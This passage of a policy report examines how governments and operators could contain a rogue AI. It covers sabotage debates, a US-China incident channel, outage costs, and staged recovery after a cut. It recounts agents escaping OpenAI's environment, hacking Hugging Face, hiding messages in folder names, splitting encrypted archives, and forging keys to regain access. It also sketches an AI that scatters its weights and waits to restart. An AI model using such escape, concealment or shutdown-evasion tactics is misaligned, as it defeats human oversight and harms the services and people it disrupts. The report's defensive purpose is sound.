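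Critics, among them the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, dispute the comparison between sabotaging rivals' data centers and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage requires a state to attack first, based on a guess about a rival's progress. Satellites can show a campus and its cooling equipment but not what its chips are computing. An attack on one site might also fail to stop a project spread over several. A state whose data center overheated by accident might blame a rival.

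Supporters answer that rival states already have the means and motive to sabotage one another's AI projects, so open rules about what would trigger an attack make a misunderstanding less likely. The threat could also deter a government from shielding a rogue AI, but it cannot deter the AI, which might not care what happens to its host state. In the Gulf example, the host state would suffer an attack for something neither it nor the American owner intended.

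Vermeer gives the starkest warning about acting alone in a RAND paper that examines detonating nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. This is a much more extreme measure than bombing one building. Vermeer writes that without credible signals to other governments, it "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" and could bring a nuclear response.

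The pulse would also work poorly against data centers. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would expose only about 100,000 km² to at least 75% of the peak field, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be better shielded than most other buildings. The attack could therefore wreck power grids while leaving many of the AI's machines intact.

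Vermeer leaves out strikes on data centers because they would be hard to carry out worldwide, and also excludes local power cuts, so the nuclear warning does not apply directly to either. A few conventional missiles would look less like the start of a nuclear war than a hundred warheads would. But a nuclear-armed country hosting the data center would still have only minutes to decide what they were, and no particular reason to believe that the target was a computer program.

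### Talking to other governments

Governments have few arrangements for such an emergency. The main new one is between the United States and China, which held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two official statements side by side. Neither statement defines an incident, and they differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House using "Super Intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI".

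Two months later, little of the channel had been put in place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

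Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, as the Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

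In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants both countries' leaders to be told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems.

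Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents, because it cannot warn other governments about incidents it doesn't know about. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for a report, which is far too long for such warnings. A hotline could not have helped in July 2026 until OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

If a rogue AI were running on a Chinese campus, American officials could still use a working channel to send Beijing the address and ask for a shutdown. They could also warn Beijing before cutting off a large site at home, so that nobody mistook the disruption for an attack or the start of one. But the channel creates no duty to act on a request, and a warning alone may change little. In 2016 the Obama administration used a similar link with Russia, set up for cyber incidents, to warn Moscow about interference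 in the American election, and Russia denied responsibility.

The two governments show little sign of going further soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China is willing to keep talking to Washington but wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

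A channel between two governments also leaves out other countries, including the host in the Gulf example. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, so a country can be a victim without hosting the AI or belonging to the channel. For nuclear accidents, governments have agreed on a broader rule. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident that could affect them, including its time and location. No equivalent treaty covers an escaped AI.

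## Harm to hospitals, payments and other services

Before asking another government to shut down a data center, or warning it about a shutdown at home, an authority has to know which services will stop. Outages in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence, because each suddenly removed infrastructure that other organizations relied on. All were accidents, and none involved a rogue AI.

### Estimating the harm before a cut

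Before cutting off a data center, an authority can identify the tenants, whom the operator can list from its leases and circuit records. The authority then needs to know which services depend on those tenants, how long each service can run without them, and whether a narrower cut would stop the AI just as well.

The operator has no record of the services that depend on a tenant, so these are the hardest to list. On 16 November 2026 a software update slowed the systems that process transactions at JPMorgan Chase. According to Jagran Josh's *US Bank Outage 2026* (2026), a secondary account, this delayed transfers involving other banks, and customers of eight banks complained. Bank of America's own systems kept working throughout. A tenant list for JPMorgan's machines would have named only JPMorgan, not the other banks whose customers were affected.

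In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on resilience, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why such lists will always be incomplete. Perrow argued that when systems are complex and tightly linked, nobody can foresee all the ways their failures will interact. An authority should therefore treat its estimate of the harm as a minimum and prefer cuts it can reverse quickly.

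How long a service can last in an outage depends on its fallback. The times below are judgments based partly on the outages described in this section.

| Service | Fallback | Time before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control links | Keep aircraft on the ground | Minutes |
| Hospital records and test results | Paper, backup computers | Hours, with the risk to patients growing |
| Bank transfers | Process them later | Hours to a day |
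| Courts and public offices | Postpone | Days |
| Training an AI model | Restart from a saved copy | None, apart from the cost |

### Email, flights and government records

The Microsoft outage that began on 12 November 2026 is the widest recent example of disruption caused by dependence on one provider. It mainly affected Exchange Online, the company's email and calendar service for organizations. Barik, in *Microsoft global outage*, reports that British police had trouble receiving online crime reports and that email failures in the National Health Service threatened to delay prescriptions. Actualno's *Над 7 млрд. долара щети* (2026) adds that British health facilities switched to paper records and backup systems, and that a Taiwanese financial firm confirmed share trades by fax. Scottish courts postponed trials, and New York suspended that Friday's evictions, according to Realitatea Financiară's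 *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026).

Reports of how long the outage lasted range from nearly a day to more than 35 hours. They differ partly because individual users regained access on 13 November, while business customers waited until the next morning.

Services that did not use Exchange Online kept working. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026), people could still send messages and hold meetings in Microsoft Teams, but they had trouble using its calendars and scheduling new meetings. Cutting one service can therefore leave the same company's other services largely working.

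The US flight stoppage on 13 November was much shorter but did more lasting damage. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* dates the technical problem to about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026) reports that departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., so the stop lasted at most four and three-quarter hours. Overloaded switches and routers had sent inconsistent data to the 22 centers that direct aircraft between airports. Aircraft already in the air landed safely, but airlines canceled about 20,000 flights over the next four days because planes and crews were in the wrong places.

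This was a failure of a telecommunications network, with no loss of power or computers. An authority that forced a carrier to drop all its traffic to isolate an AI could do similar damage, which is a good reason to disconnect a single customer instead.

Services can take months to restore when the machines themselves are destroyed. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon destroyed 96 systems. Staff shut down another 551 to protect them, which took 647 offline in all, including mobile identity cards and the post office's banking services. Civil servants also lost 858 TB of files that had no copy outside the building. The government needed about three months to restore all the systems. An operator facing a forced cut might likewise switch off neighboring equipment that the authority had meant to spare.

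Two failures in October 2025 spread far beyond the site or service where they began. On 20 October, a fault in the software that manages name lookups for one Amazon database service in northern Virginia disrupted apps, payment services and some British banks for much of a day, although the buildings never lost power or cooling. A week later, a failure at Microsoft's cloud, Azure, lasted more than eight hours and affected at least one airline, an airport and a large telecom company. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* described it as less disruptive than Amazon's, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

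A cooling failure took down the CME exchange's trading systems in November 2025. CME had a backup site but did not move there because it expected a quick repair. An authority should ask tenants whether they have a fallback and when they last used it.

### How analysts put a price on an outage

The consultancy Anderson Economic Group (AEG) estimated the cost of both the Microsoft outage and the ground stop. *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* (Mathews, 2026) puts the cost of the ground stop at just over $1.9 billion, most of it from cancellations. AEG counted delays and cancellations from 13 to 16 November and subtracted the usual daily numbers. It then valued passengers' lost time and added their spending on hotels, meals and ground transport. For people who gave up their trips, it used what the trip would have cost, which is probably less than the trip was worth to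 them.

That figure leaves out the airlines, and analysts disagree about their losses. The brokerage Bernstein put the cost to the four largest US airlines at about $345 million, with a range of $270–430 million, according to The Business Times' *Top four US airlines could face US$345 million hit*. The investment firm Raymond James expected losses of more than $1 billion for nine American and Canadian airlines. Its upper estimate for American Airlines alone, $354 million according to Asianet Newsable's *US Airlines Expected To Lose $1B From FAA Nationwide Grounding*, is higher than Bernstein's central estimate for all four. Together, the estimated losses of passengers and airlines come to between $2.2 billion and $3 billion for a stop of less than five hours.

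AEG's figure for the Microsoft outage, about $7 billion, is harder to trust. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) compares it with AEG's estimate for the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, $10.7 billion adjusted for inflation. It seems unlikely that losing email for a day and a half did two-thirds as much damage as a blackout that affected 50 million people. Microsoft kept delayed messages for up to 48 hours so that they would eventually arrive, and many people probably caught up on their work the following week. Cuthbertson, in *Microsoft outage is ‘one of the most economically damaging in history’*, concedes that nobody can accurately measure the total cost of such outages, and some of it falls on organizations that don't use Microsoft.

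Estimates by industry are more useful for deciding whom to protect. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows machines in July 2024, the cloud insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies had lost $5.4 billion. It put losses at $1.94 billion for health care companies and $1.15 billion for banks, together more than half the total, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*. The $44 million average in that title must cover only the companies that the update hit, since $5.4 billion divided by $44 million is about 120. These estimates count only financial losses, not harm to patients.

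### Cutting off a whole country

Estimates for national internet shutdowns rest on a simpler formula. The best known is by Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who in 2016 estimated that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over one year had cost at least $2.4 billion. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, has built a public calculator partly on West's method. In outline:

cost = output per day × share of output from the digital economy × days × a multiplier for knock-on effects

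Suppose a country produces $400 billion a year, roughly as much as Iran, with 6% from the digital economy. Without a multiplier, a shutdown would cost about $66 million a day. Over the roughly 87 days of Iran's second shutdown in 2026, that would add up to $5.7 billion.

The formula assumes the same loss every day, but some sales on the first day are only postponed, and after two months some companies have closed for good. It also leaves out businesses that sell nothing online but need the internet to order stock or pay staff. West called the results conservative because they omit lost tax revenue and investors' loss of confidence.

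Such figures are uncertain, as a comparison with the November outage shows. In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a highly connected country loses $23.6 million a day per 10 million people when its internet goes down. For the United States, that is about $800 million a day, a fraction of what AEG estimated for a day and a half without Microsoft email. Prices and dependence on the internet have risen since 2016, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. An authority could reasonably use these methods to compare shutdowns, but not to decide whether a shutdown is worth its cost.

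None of them counts deaths either, although a shutdown that also stops telephones, as Afghanistan's did, prevents people from calling an ambulance.

### Deaths in long blackouts

The clearest measurement of deaths from a blackout comes from New York City, which lost power for about a day in August 2003. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in the city with the number expected for the season and weather, and found that about 90 more people died than expected, an increase of 28%. Deaths from both disease and accidents rose, although most hospitals had generators.

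Longer outages in bad weather do more harm. In February 2021, millions of Texans lost power during a winter storm, some for several days. The state counted 246 deaths, mostly from cold, and outside estimates ran as high as about 700. Some people died of carbon monoxide poisoning after heating their homes with cars, grills or generators. Researchers at George Washington University attributed 2,975 deaths in Puerto Rico to Hurricane Maria, during the storm and the following six months, when much of the island had no electricity. The storm also destroyed roads, clinics and water systems, so nobody knows how many of those deaths the blackout caused.

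Hospitals are better prepared for power cuts than homes are. American hospitals must have emergency generators that start within seconds, and the main accrediting body asks them to plan for 96 hours without outside help. People who use ventilators or oxygen machines at home may have a few hours of battery power.

Losing computers can also kill people when a hospital still has power. Hannah Neprash and colleagues studied elderly patients who were in American hospitals when attacks began with ransomware, software that locks computers until the victim pays. About 3 in 100 such patients would normally have died in the hospital, but about 4 in 100 died during an attack. A data center shutdown that disabled a hospital's records might have a similar effect, though ransomware attacks often disable more equipment and last for weeks.

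### Cutting only the AI chips

The outages above involved email, routers, payment software, name lookup, government records and an exchange, and none of them began with the loss of AI chips. If an authority can stop the AI hardware and leave the ordinary servers running, it can probably avoid most of this harm.

How easily AI can be shut down without disrupting other services depends on the site. Racks that draw 130 kW need liquid cooling and heavy power connections that ordinary data halls lack, so large AI clusters usually have their own halls or buildings. Campuses such as Abilene and Colossus exist almost entirely for AI. Microsoft left its AI chips in Atlanta without backup power, which suggests that it can tolerate losing them more easily than its other equipment.

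In cloud regions, an AI hall may share a substation, a chilled-water system or fiber routes with halls that run databases and websites. Shutting off the shared equipment would stop all of them, whereas opening the breakers that feed the AI racks would spare the rest. At a colocation site, a bank's ordinary servers may stand a few meters from a rack leased for AI.

Some ordinary services also use AI chips. Social networks and shops use them to choose what people see, and some payment companies use them to check for fraud. A shop could still sell things without recommendations, but a payment company without its fraud checks would have to approve more fraudulent payments or refuse more legitimate ones.

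Ordinary servers can also hold part of the rogue system. Cloud companies often keep model weights in general storage, and agents may run their tools on machines without AI chips, as OpenAI's agents did at Modal. Cutting off only the AI chips could therefore leave those parts in place.

### Services that depend on the models

Sparing ordinary servers protects fewer services if those services rely on AI models. The November outage is evidence of the reverse, that AI tools rely on ordinary services. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for connecting to Microsoft's services malfunctioned, and Microsoft's assistant Copilot lost access to users' emails and files. Nobody has an equally good measurement of what happens to hospitals or banks when AI models stop.

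Surveys suggest that dependence on AI is growing but still uneven. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which almost a quarter said they used AI agents at least moderately. The share among all firms is lower. Important public systems are adopting AI as well. The US air traffic system recently began introducing an AI-enhanced tool called SMART, whose maker quickly denied any part in the ground stop, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

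The harm from a shutdown depends on whether a service can continue without the model. A programmer who loses an assistant works more slowly, but a company that has replaced its call center staff with agents can't rehire them in a day. Many customers could switch to another company's model, as Anthropic's customers could when it withdrew Mythos and Fable in June 2026, but only if the other companies had spare chips. A hospital could also keep a small local model in reserve, like the one Hugging Face turned to in July.

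The harm from cutting off only the AI chips will therefore probably grow each year. Gruetzemacher describes the extreme case of this trend as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or can no longer agree to switch it off.

### The three targets and a regional blackout

If the authority knows exactly where the AI is, shutting down any of the three test targets does fairly little harm to others. Shutting down the rack mainly harms the customer who leases it and that customer's clients. At the campus, the harm depends on what the chips are doing. If they are training a model, the owner loses money but nobody else loses a service. If they are answering users, the campus could be serving about 240 million people at half its peak rate, generating 10,000 tokens a day for each. The scattered servers have perhaps a thousand owners,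 many of whom might be glad to learn that someone else was using their machines.

| Target | If the exact machines are known | If only the surrounding area is known |
|---|---|---|
| The rack | One customer loses service | Every customer in the building loses service, perhaps a hundred |
| The campus | One company's AI users lose service, or none do | Other large sites on the same grid lose power too |
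| The scattered servers | About 1,000 owners lose a machine | Up to a million homes lose power, at 1,000 homes per neighborhood |

Putting a price on the middle row, or on a shared building, is difficult. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites a figure from Splunk, a software company that sells monitoring tools, of about $900,000 an hour for downtime. Multiplying that by a hundred tenants gives $90 million an hour for a building, which is almost certainly too high because many tenants are small and some have copies elsewhere.

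Copies elsewhere are also the reason that harm rises faster than the number of buildings cut. Suppose that an AI is in one of 60 equally likely data centers, about as many as dropped off the grid in Virginia in 2024. Half of the ordinary services run in a single building, and the other half can run from either of two buildings chosen at random:

| Buildings cut | Chance of stopping the AI | Single-building services lost | Two-building services lost |
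|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | None |
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A service that runs in two buildings fails only if both lose power, so cutting off a few buildings rarely disables it. Cutting off all 60 buildings instead of 6 makes the authority ten times as likely to stop the AI but disables more than a hundred times as many of these services. They are usually the important ones, because hospitals and banks pay for a second site. The authority could instead cut off the buildings one after another, but the first cut might warn the AI.

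A regional blackout is the extreme case. One day without power in northern Virginia, which has about 3 million people, would kill around 34 of them at the death rate Anderson and Bell found in New York. It would cost about $640 million at AEG's cost per person for the 2003 blackout. Both figures are rough, because the New York blackout happened in hot weather and northern Virginia is less densely built. The estimated death toll is more than three times the number that would count as a loss-of-control incident under the AI Kill Switch Act.

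A blackout would not stop the AI that day if its data center had diesel generators. Vermeer proposes a test for nuclear pulses that also applies to blackouts. The attack has to reduce the AI's ability to threaten people more than it reduces people's ability to respond. A blackout that left the data centers running would fail that test.

### Making a cut less harmful

Several measures would reduce the harm, and most of them would also help in ordinary outages.

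Offline fallbacks let a service continue without its computers. British health facilities could turn to paper forms in November. Sweden's central bank aimed to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card for up to seven days without a connection, starting in July 2026. Simple preparations also help. Matt Saunders of the consultancy Adaptavist told Cuthbertson that people could hold meetings by phone, but not if all their numbers were in the system that had failed.

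Priority arrangements keep essential customers connected when others lose service. American telecom companies already restore certain emergency circuits first, and utilities keep lists of hospitals and other sites to spare in rotating blackouts. The lists have to be accurate. In Texas in 2021, utilities cut power to many natural gas facilities that had not registered as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. The AI could also escape through customers who stay online.

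A utility can cut power to one customer without affecting others if each has a separate feed. A 100 MW campus normally has its own substation, so the utility can disconnect it alone. Where AI shares a site with other services, regulators could require cloud companies to put AI halls on their own circuits in new buildings, which would be much cheaper than rewiring old ones.

Redundancy can make a shutdown harder, however. A second power feed or a generator keeps the AI running along with the hospital's records, whereas paper forms and offline card payments help only people. A government that wanted to keep the option of a shutdown would therefore spend first on fallbacks that an AI can't use.

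Gruetzemacher argues that this kind of preparation makes a shutdown more likely when it is needed, because leaders will authorize one more readily if they expect the harm to be manageable. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food supply, medicines and backup for the power system. Expecting people to act quickly might also deter an AI from trying to take control, though this assumes the AI plans ahead and knows how well people have prepared.

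A simple calculation shows why cost affects timing. A cut is worth making if:

chance that the threat is real × chance that the cut works × harm prevented > cost of the cut

Suppose the AI would do $10 billion of damage. Shutting down its rack might cost $1 million and have a 50% chance of working, because there may be a copy elsewhere. The shutdown would be justified if the chance that the threat is real exceeded 0.02%. A regional blackout that cost $640 million and had a 10% chance of working would need a 64% chance, before counting any deaths. Officials are rarely that confident early on, when Gruetzemacher expects a cut to work best. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds would be far apart under most plausible ones.

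An authority following this argument, cutting racks whenever the chance of a real threat passed 0.02%, would nearly always be wrong, and Thierer's worry about mistaken or abusive orders would apply to each cut. The customers would bear the cost. The financial adviser Samuel Mather-Holgate told Cuthbertson that most businesses would recover little more than service credits from Microsoft, and insurance policies commonly exclude losses from government orders. A fund that promptly compensated wrongly disconnected customers would make frequent small cuts fairer and give colocation operators one less reason to refuse.

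## Restoring service without restarting the AI

A customer whose rack was cut off by mistake wants it back within hours. But opening a breaker or unplugging a cable only contains an AI system, so reversing the cut too early may start the same system again.

### What survives a power cut

Cutting the power does not erase a server's drives. A common industry standard requires data center drives to hold data for at least three months without power, even at the end of their rated life, so the 525 GB model file would survive almost any outage. Many clusters also relaunch interrupted jobs automatically when the machines come back on, so the AI could restart without anyone deciding that it should.

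Copies of the AI may exist elsewhere too. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before neutralizing the threat "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions". Containing the system again could be harder, because it would have learned from its first attempt.

Gruetzemacher imagines an adversarial AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that authorities are relaxing their measures, the program restarts the AI with a prompt written in advance. The 525 GB of weights would take up about 53 MB on each of 10,000 phones, less than many apps do.

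This is conjecture, and Gruetzemacher concedes that a model running across such devices would be extremely slow. To be useful, the copy would have to move to a server with suitable chips, so investigators would do better to watch rented and stolen AI servers than to search phones. Agents have already hidden data this way on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents encrypted a 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public site.

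### Emotet came back after ten months

In January 2021, police took over the servers of Emotet, a network of infected computers that had sent spam and given other criminals a way into its victims' machines. Police also arranged a mass removal of the malware from infected computers on 25 April. In *Emotet Returns*, Duncan (2021) describes leftover emails in the weeks after the takedown, then no new Emotet until 15 November.

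Emotet returned through TrickBot, a separate criminal network whose own malware was on many machines and stayed there after police removed Emotet. According to Cisco Talos, TrickBot's servers sent infected computers a command to download and run a new version of Emotet. TrickBot had survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020, as Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues note. Computer Weekly reports that Kimberly Goody of the security company Mandiant had warned at the time of the takedown that partners such as TrickBot could help rebuild Emotet.

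The case mostly supports Gruetzemacher, although Emotet did not recover at once. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) quotes researchers who thought the new network was not very large, and the article itself says Emotet would struggle to regain its old size within months. But by early 2022, about a year after the takedown, security companies again ranked Emotet among the most common malware.

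Emotet also had human operators who still had its source code. A hidden copy of a capable model would not need human operators, because the file contains both the program and the skill to run it.

### Rebuilding the server but keeping the model

OpenAI's first attempt to recover, in early July 2026, failed much faster. Staff took the compromised package server offline on 5 July and kept its storage as evidence. They removed the shared credential, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC the next day. Just under 12 hours later, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, so the repair seemed to work. About 47 hours after the server came online, agents reached the internet by another route.

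The agents also rebuilt their message board, this time by hiding messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained them while earlier agents were using the first board, and found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. The habit was therefore probably in the weights, which rebuilding a server does not change.

Another failure occurred on 19 July, when agents running a different model found a signing key and forging tools that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original model would not have prevented this.

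The second recovery came much closer to neutralization. OpenAI began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, including its database and storage, and disabled 311 folders that the agents had used for messages. It blocked all outgoing traffic from the research environment at first and later removed the package server from that environment. It also shut down the model family and locked away the weights.

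### Six stages

The order of the steps below is based on what worked and failed in July, but the tests for moving to the next step are inferences. An "image" here means a ready-made copy of a machine's software.

| Stage | Work | What justifies moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the site isolated | Unplug network links and clear the queue of waiting jobs before restoring any power | Nobody can connect from inside or outside, and the carriers' counters show no traffic |
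| Preserve evidence | Copy working memory if machines are still running, then drives and logs | Two copies match, and someone outside the company holds one |
| Inventory storage and credentials | List every drive, backup, cloud account, key and login the system could have reached | The list agrees with billing and access records, and every item has a known owner |
| Rebuild from trusted images | Wipe or replace drives, reinstall software and firmware, issue new credentials | The software matches an offline copy, and the old credentials fail everywhere |
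| Reconnect in stages | Restore ordinary services, then a few AI racks with limited outgoing traffic, then the rest | Testers cannot repeat the escape or a variation on it, and no connection is unexplained |
| Watch for recurrence | Monitor traffic, plant decoys, tell other operators what to look for | The watch becomes less intensive but has no fixed end |

Gruetzemacher similarly writes that an authority that contained an AI by cutting power alone may need to disable the network before the power returns, to keep the AI contained.

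Preserving evidence can matter more than it seems to at the time. OpenAI had preserved files from its agents' outside storage account, which staff might have deleted instead, and those files helped it recognize that the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The model's weights are also evidence. OpenAI moved the affected models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Keeping one offline copy lets investigators test whether new monitors would catch the same behavior. They should examine the weights without running the model where possible, because it could try to deceive them while running.

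To restore service from an image it can trust, an operator needs a copy from before the first known intrusion, or fresh software from the supplier. Agents first wrote a file to OpenAI's package server on 20 April, 76 days before staff took the server offline, so a backup from June would have contained the agents' files. On the leased rack in the Brown example, no version of the firm's adapted model is trustworthy, so the firm would have to go back to the developer's original and adapt it again.

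Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because responders could not distinguish stray benchmark code from real intrusion tools, according to a SANS Institute article by Rob T. Lee. The agents' logs also contained invented material. Lee concludes that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. He also helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked.

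An operator who rebuilds still needs to investigate. OpenAI's rebuild on 6 July failed partly because the managers in charge had not understood what the agents were doing.

### A diagnostic safe mode

Gruetzemacher suggests that machines should restart in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until people have verified that the threat is gone, and that AI data centers may need their own version of this mode. The proposal does not include a design. A server could start from a read-only drive with its network off and its model software disabled, and report only what is on its drives, which accounts exist and whether its firmware has changed.

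*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) describes a more ambitious version for superintelligent AI. A kill signal would put every device into a safe mode that removes the AI's code. Each device would then act as a decoy, listening for surviving copies nearby, and its owner would notice no difference. This would require cooperation from the world's device makers and software that can recognize the AI's code, and there is no sign of either.

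Decoys are practical on a smaller scale. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. An operator could leave a fake password where the rogue system had found a real one. If anyone later tried the fake password, the operator would know that a copy of the system, or someone who had received the system's notes, was still active.

A safe mode would probably have helped with both failures on the machines themselves. Operators might have found the forging tools by checking the storage of OpenAI's server, and TrickBot by checking the machines infected with Emotet for any unfamiliar program, not just Emotet. But a safe mode does not run the model, so it would not have revealed the model's habit of looking for ways out. Before returning a model to service, an operator would also have to run a few monitored copies on an isolated network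 and see whether they try to escape.

Vermeer has proposed an AI that hunts down a rogue one. Gruetzemacher thinks it would be more useful for neutralizing a rogue AI than for containing it, but warns that it would probably need as much freedom as its target. That freedom would be less dangerous on an isolated site, though nobody has shown that such an AI would work.

### The cost of another day

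Every hour offline uses up more of the paper forms, spare capacity and patience that let customers cope. Meanwhile, each additional day of searching tends to find less, because investigators check the likeliest places first. Another day of isolation is worthwhile if:

chance that a threat remains × chance that another day's work removes it × harm prevented > cost of the day

Suppose again that the AI could do $10 billion of damage. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that it is still on the site and, if it is, a 2% chance that another day's work would remove it. That day then prevents an expected $10 million of damage. At the H100 rental prices used earlier, the rack's chips earn about $4,300–6,900 a day and the campus's about $2.4–3.9 million. An authority could therefore reasonably isolate either for weeks, unless customers' losses were large, but it could not justify a regional blackout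 at $640 million a day.

The best way to relieve the pressure to restore service is therefore to isolate a smaller area. A colocation operator can reconnect neighboring customers once it has checked that nothing on the isolated rack reached their machines. Gruetzemacher calls leaving the containment in place the one sure way to neutralize a threat, and adds that replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would replace equipment on a large scale unless the damage had become almost existential. For a single rack, though, replacement is ordinary maintenance, and the operator can install new drives, lock the old ones away and have the customer running again within days.

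### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

A search can show that particular machines are clean, but not that the AI has no copy elsewhere. Some doubt remains even with a complete list of machines. If each of the 1,000 scattered servers had a 99.9% chance of being properly cleaned, the chance that all of them were clean would be about 37%.

A quiet period is weaker evidence than it looks. Let p be the chance that a copy survived and d the chance that a surviving copy would have revealed itself by now. After a period with no sign of it, the chance that a copy exists is:

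p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

If p, the chance that the AI survived, is 20% and d, the chance that a survivor would show itself within a month, is 50%, then a month with no sign of it lowers the chance of survival to 11%. If d is 90%, the chance falls to 2.4%. If a survivor is waiting for people to relax, d is close to zero and the chance stays near 20%.

Measurements of outgoing data are better evidence. If a carrier's own counters recorded only 20 GB leaving the building between the last time the site was known to be clean and the cut, a 525 GB file did not leave by that route. The threshold for suspicion should be well below the file's size, because a system might compress its weights or send a smaller model. This evidence does not help with an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

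### How the July incidents ended

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and found its published software clean. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. The announcement covered only Hugging Face's own systems, and the model behind the attack was still running. OpenAI did not shut down the last copy from that model family until 29 July.

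OpenAI kept adding to its public statement, OpenAI (2026), until 26 August, when it linked to the full findings. By then it had set conditions for restarting work with the models case by case, including restricted networks, monitoring and review. Even the lower-risk cyber tests were not automatically allowed to resume. But OpenAI still had to clarify in its plan who approves a restoration.

Outsiders checked only part of this. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research did a separate review, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the failed rebuild of 5–6 July and the clean-up that began on 19 July, so their report is little help in judging whether the threat was gone.

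### How much evidence is enough

The standards suggested here depend on whether the system tried to survive and whether it could have left.

For a low-severity incident on known machines, an operator could restart after meeting four conditions:

- It can explain how the system got out, and testers using capable agents cannot repeat the escape or find a similar one.
- It has replaced every credential the system could have read.
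- Independent traffic counts show that the weights did not leave, or the weights were already public and add little new danger.
- Someone outside the team that wants to restart has agreed, and staff can cut the system off again within minutes.

A month of close monitoring should follow. OpenAI would have failed the first condition when it resumed testing on 7 July.

After a severe incident, in which a capable system resisted shutdown and had time to copy itself, the authority should assume that a copy survives. Service can still return if the site would be hard for that copy to retake. The site needs new drives and credentials, examiners not chosen by the owner must be able to see the whole period of the incident, and a shutdown drill must succeed on the rebuilt site. Hospitals and payment systems should come back first, on separate hardware, and the AI racks should come back last, without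 the model that escaped.

Monitoring for remaining copies should last well over a year, since the Emotet botnet returned after almost ten months. Other data center operators should receive the same list of warning signs. Officials who announce that service is back should also say that a copy may remain, because those operators will probably stop looking if they hear that the threat is over.
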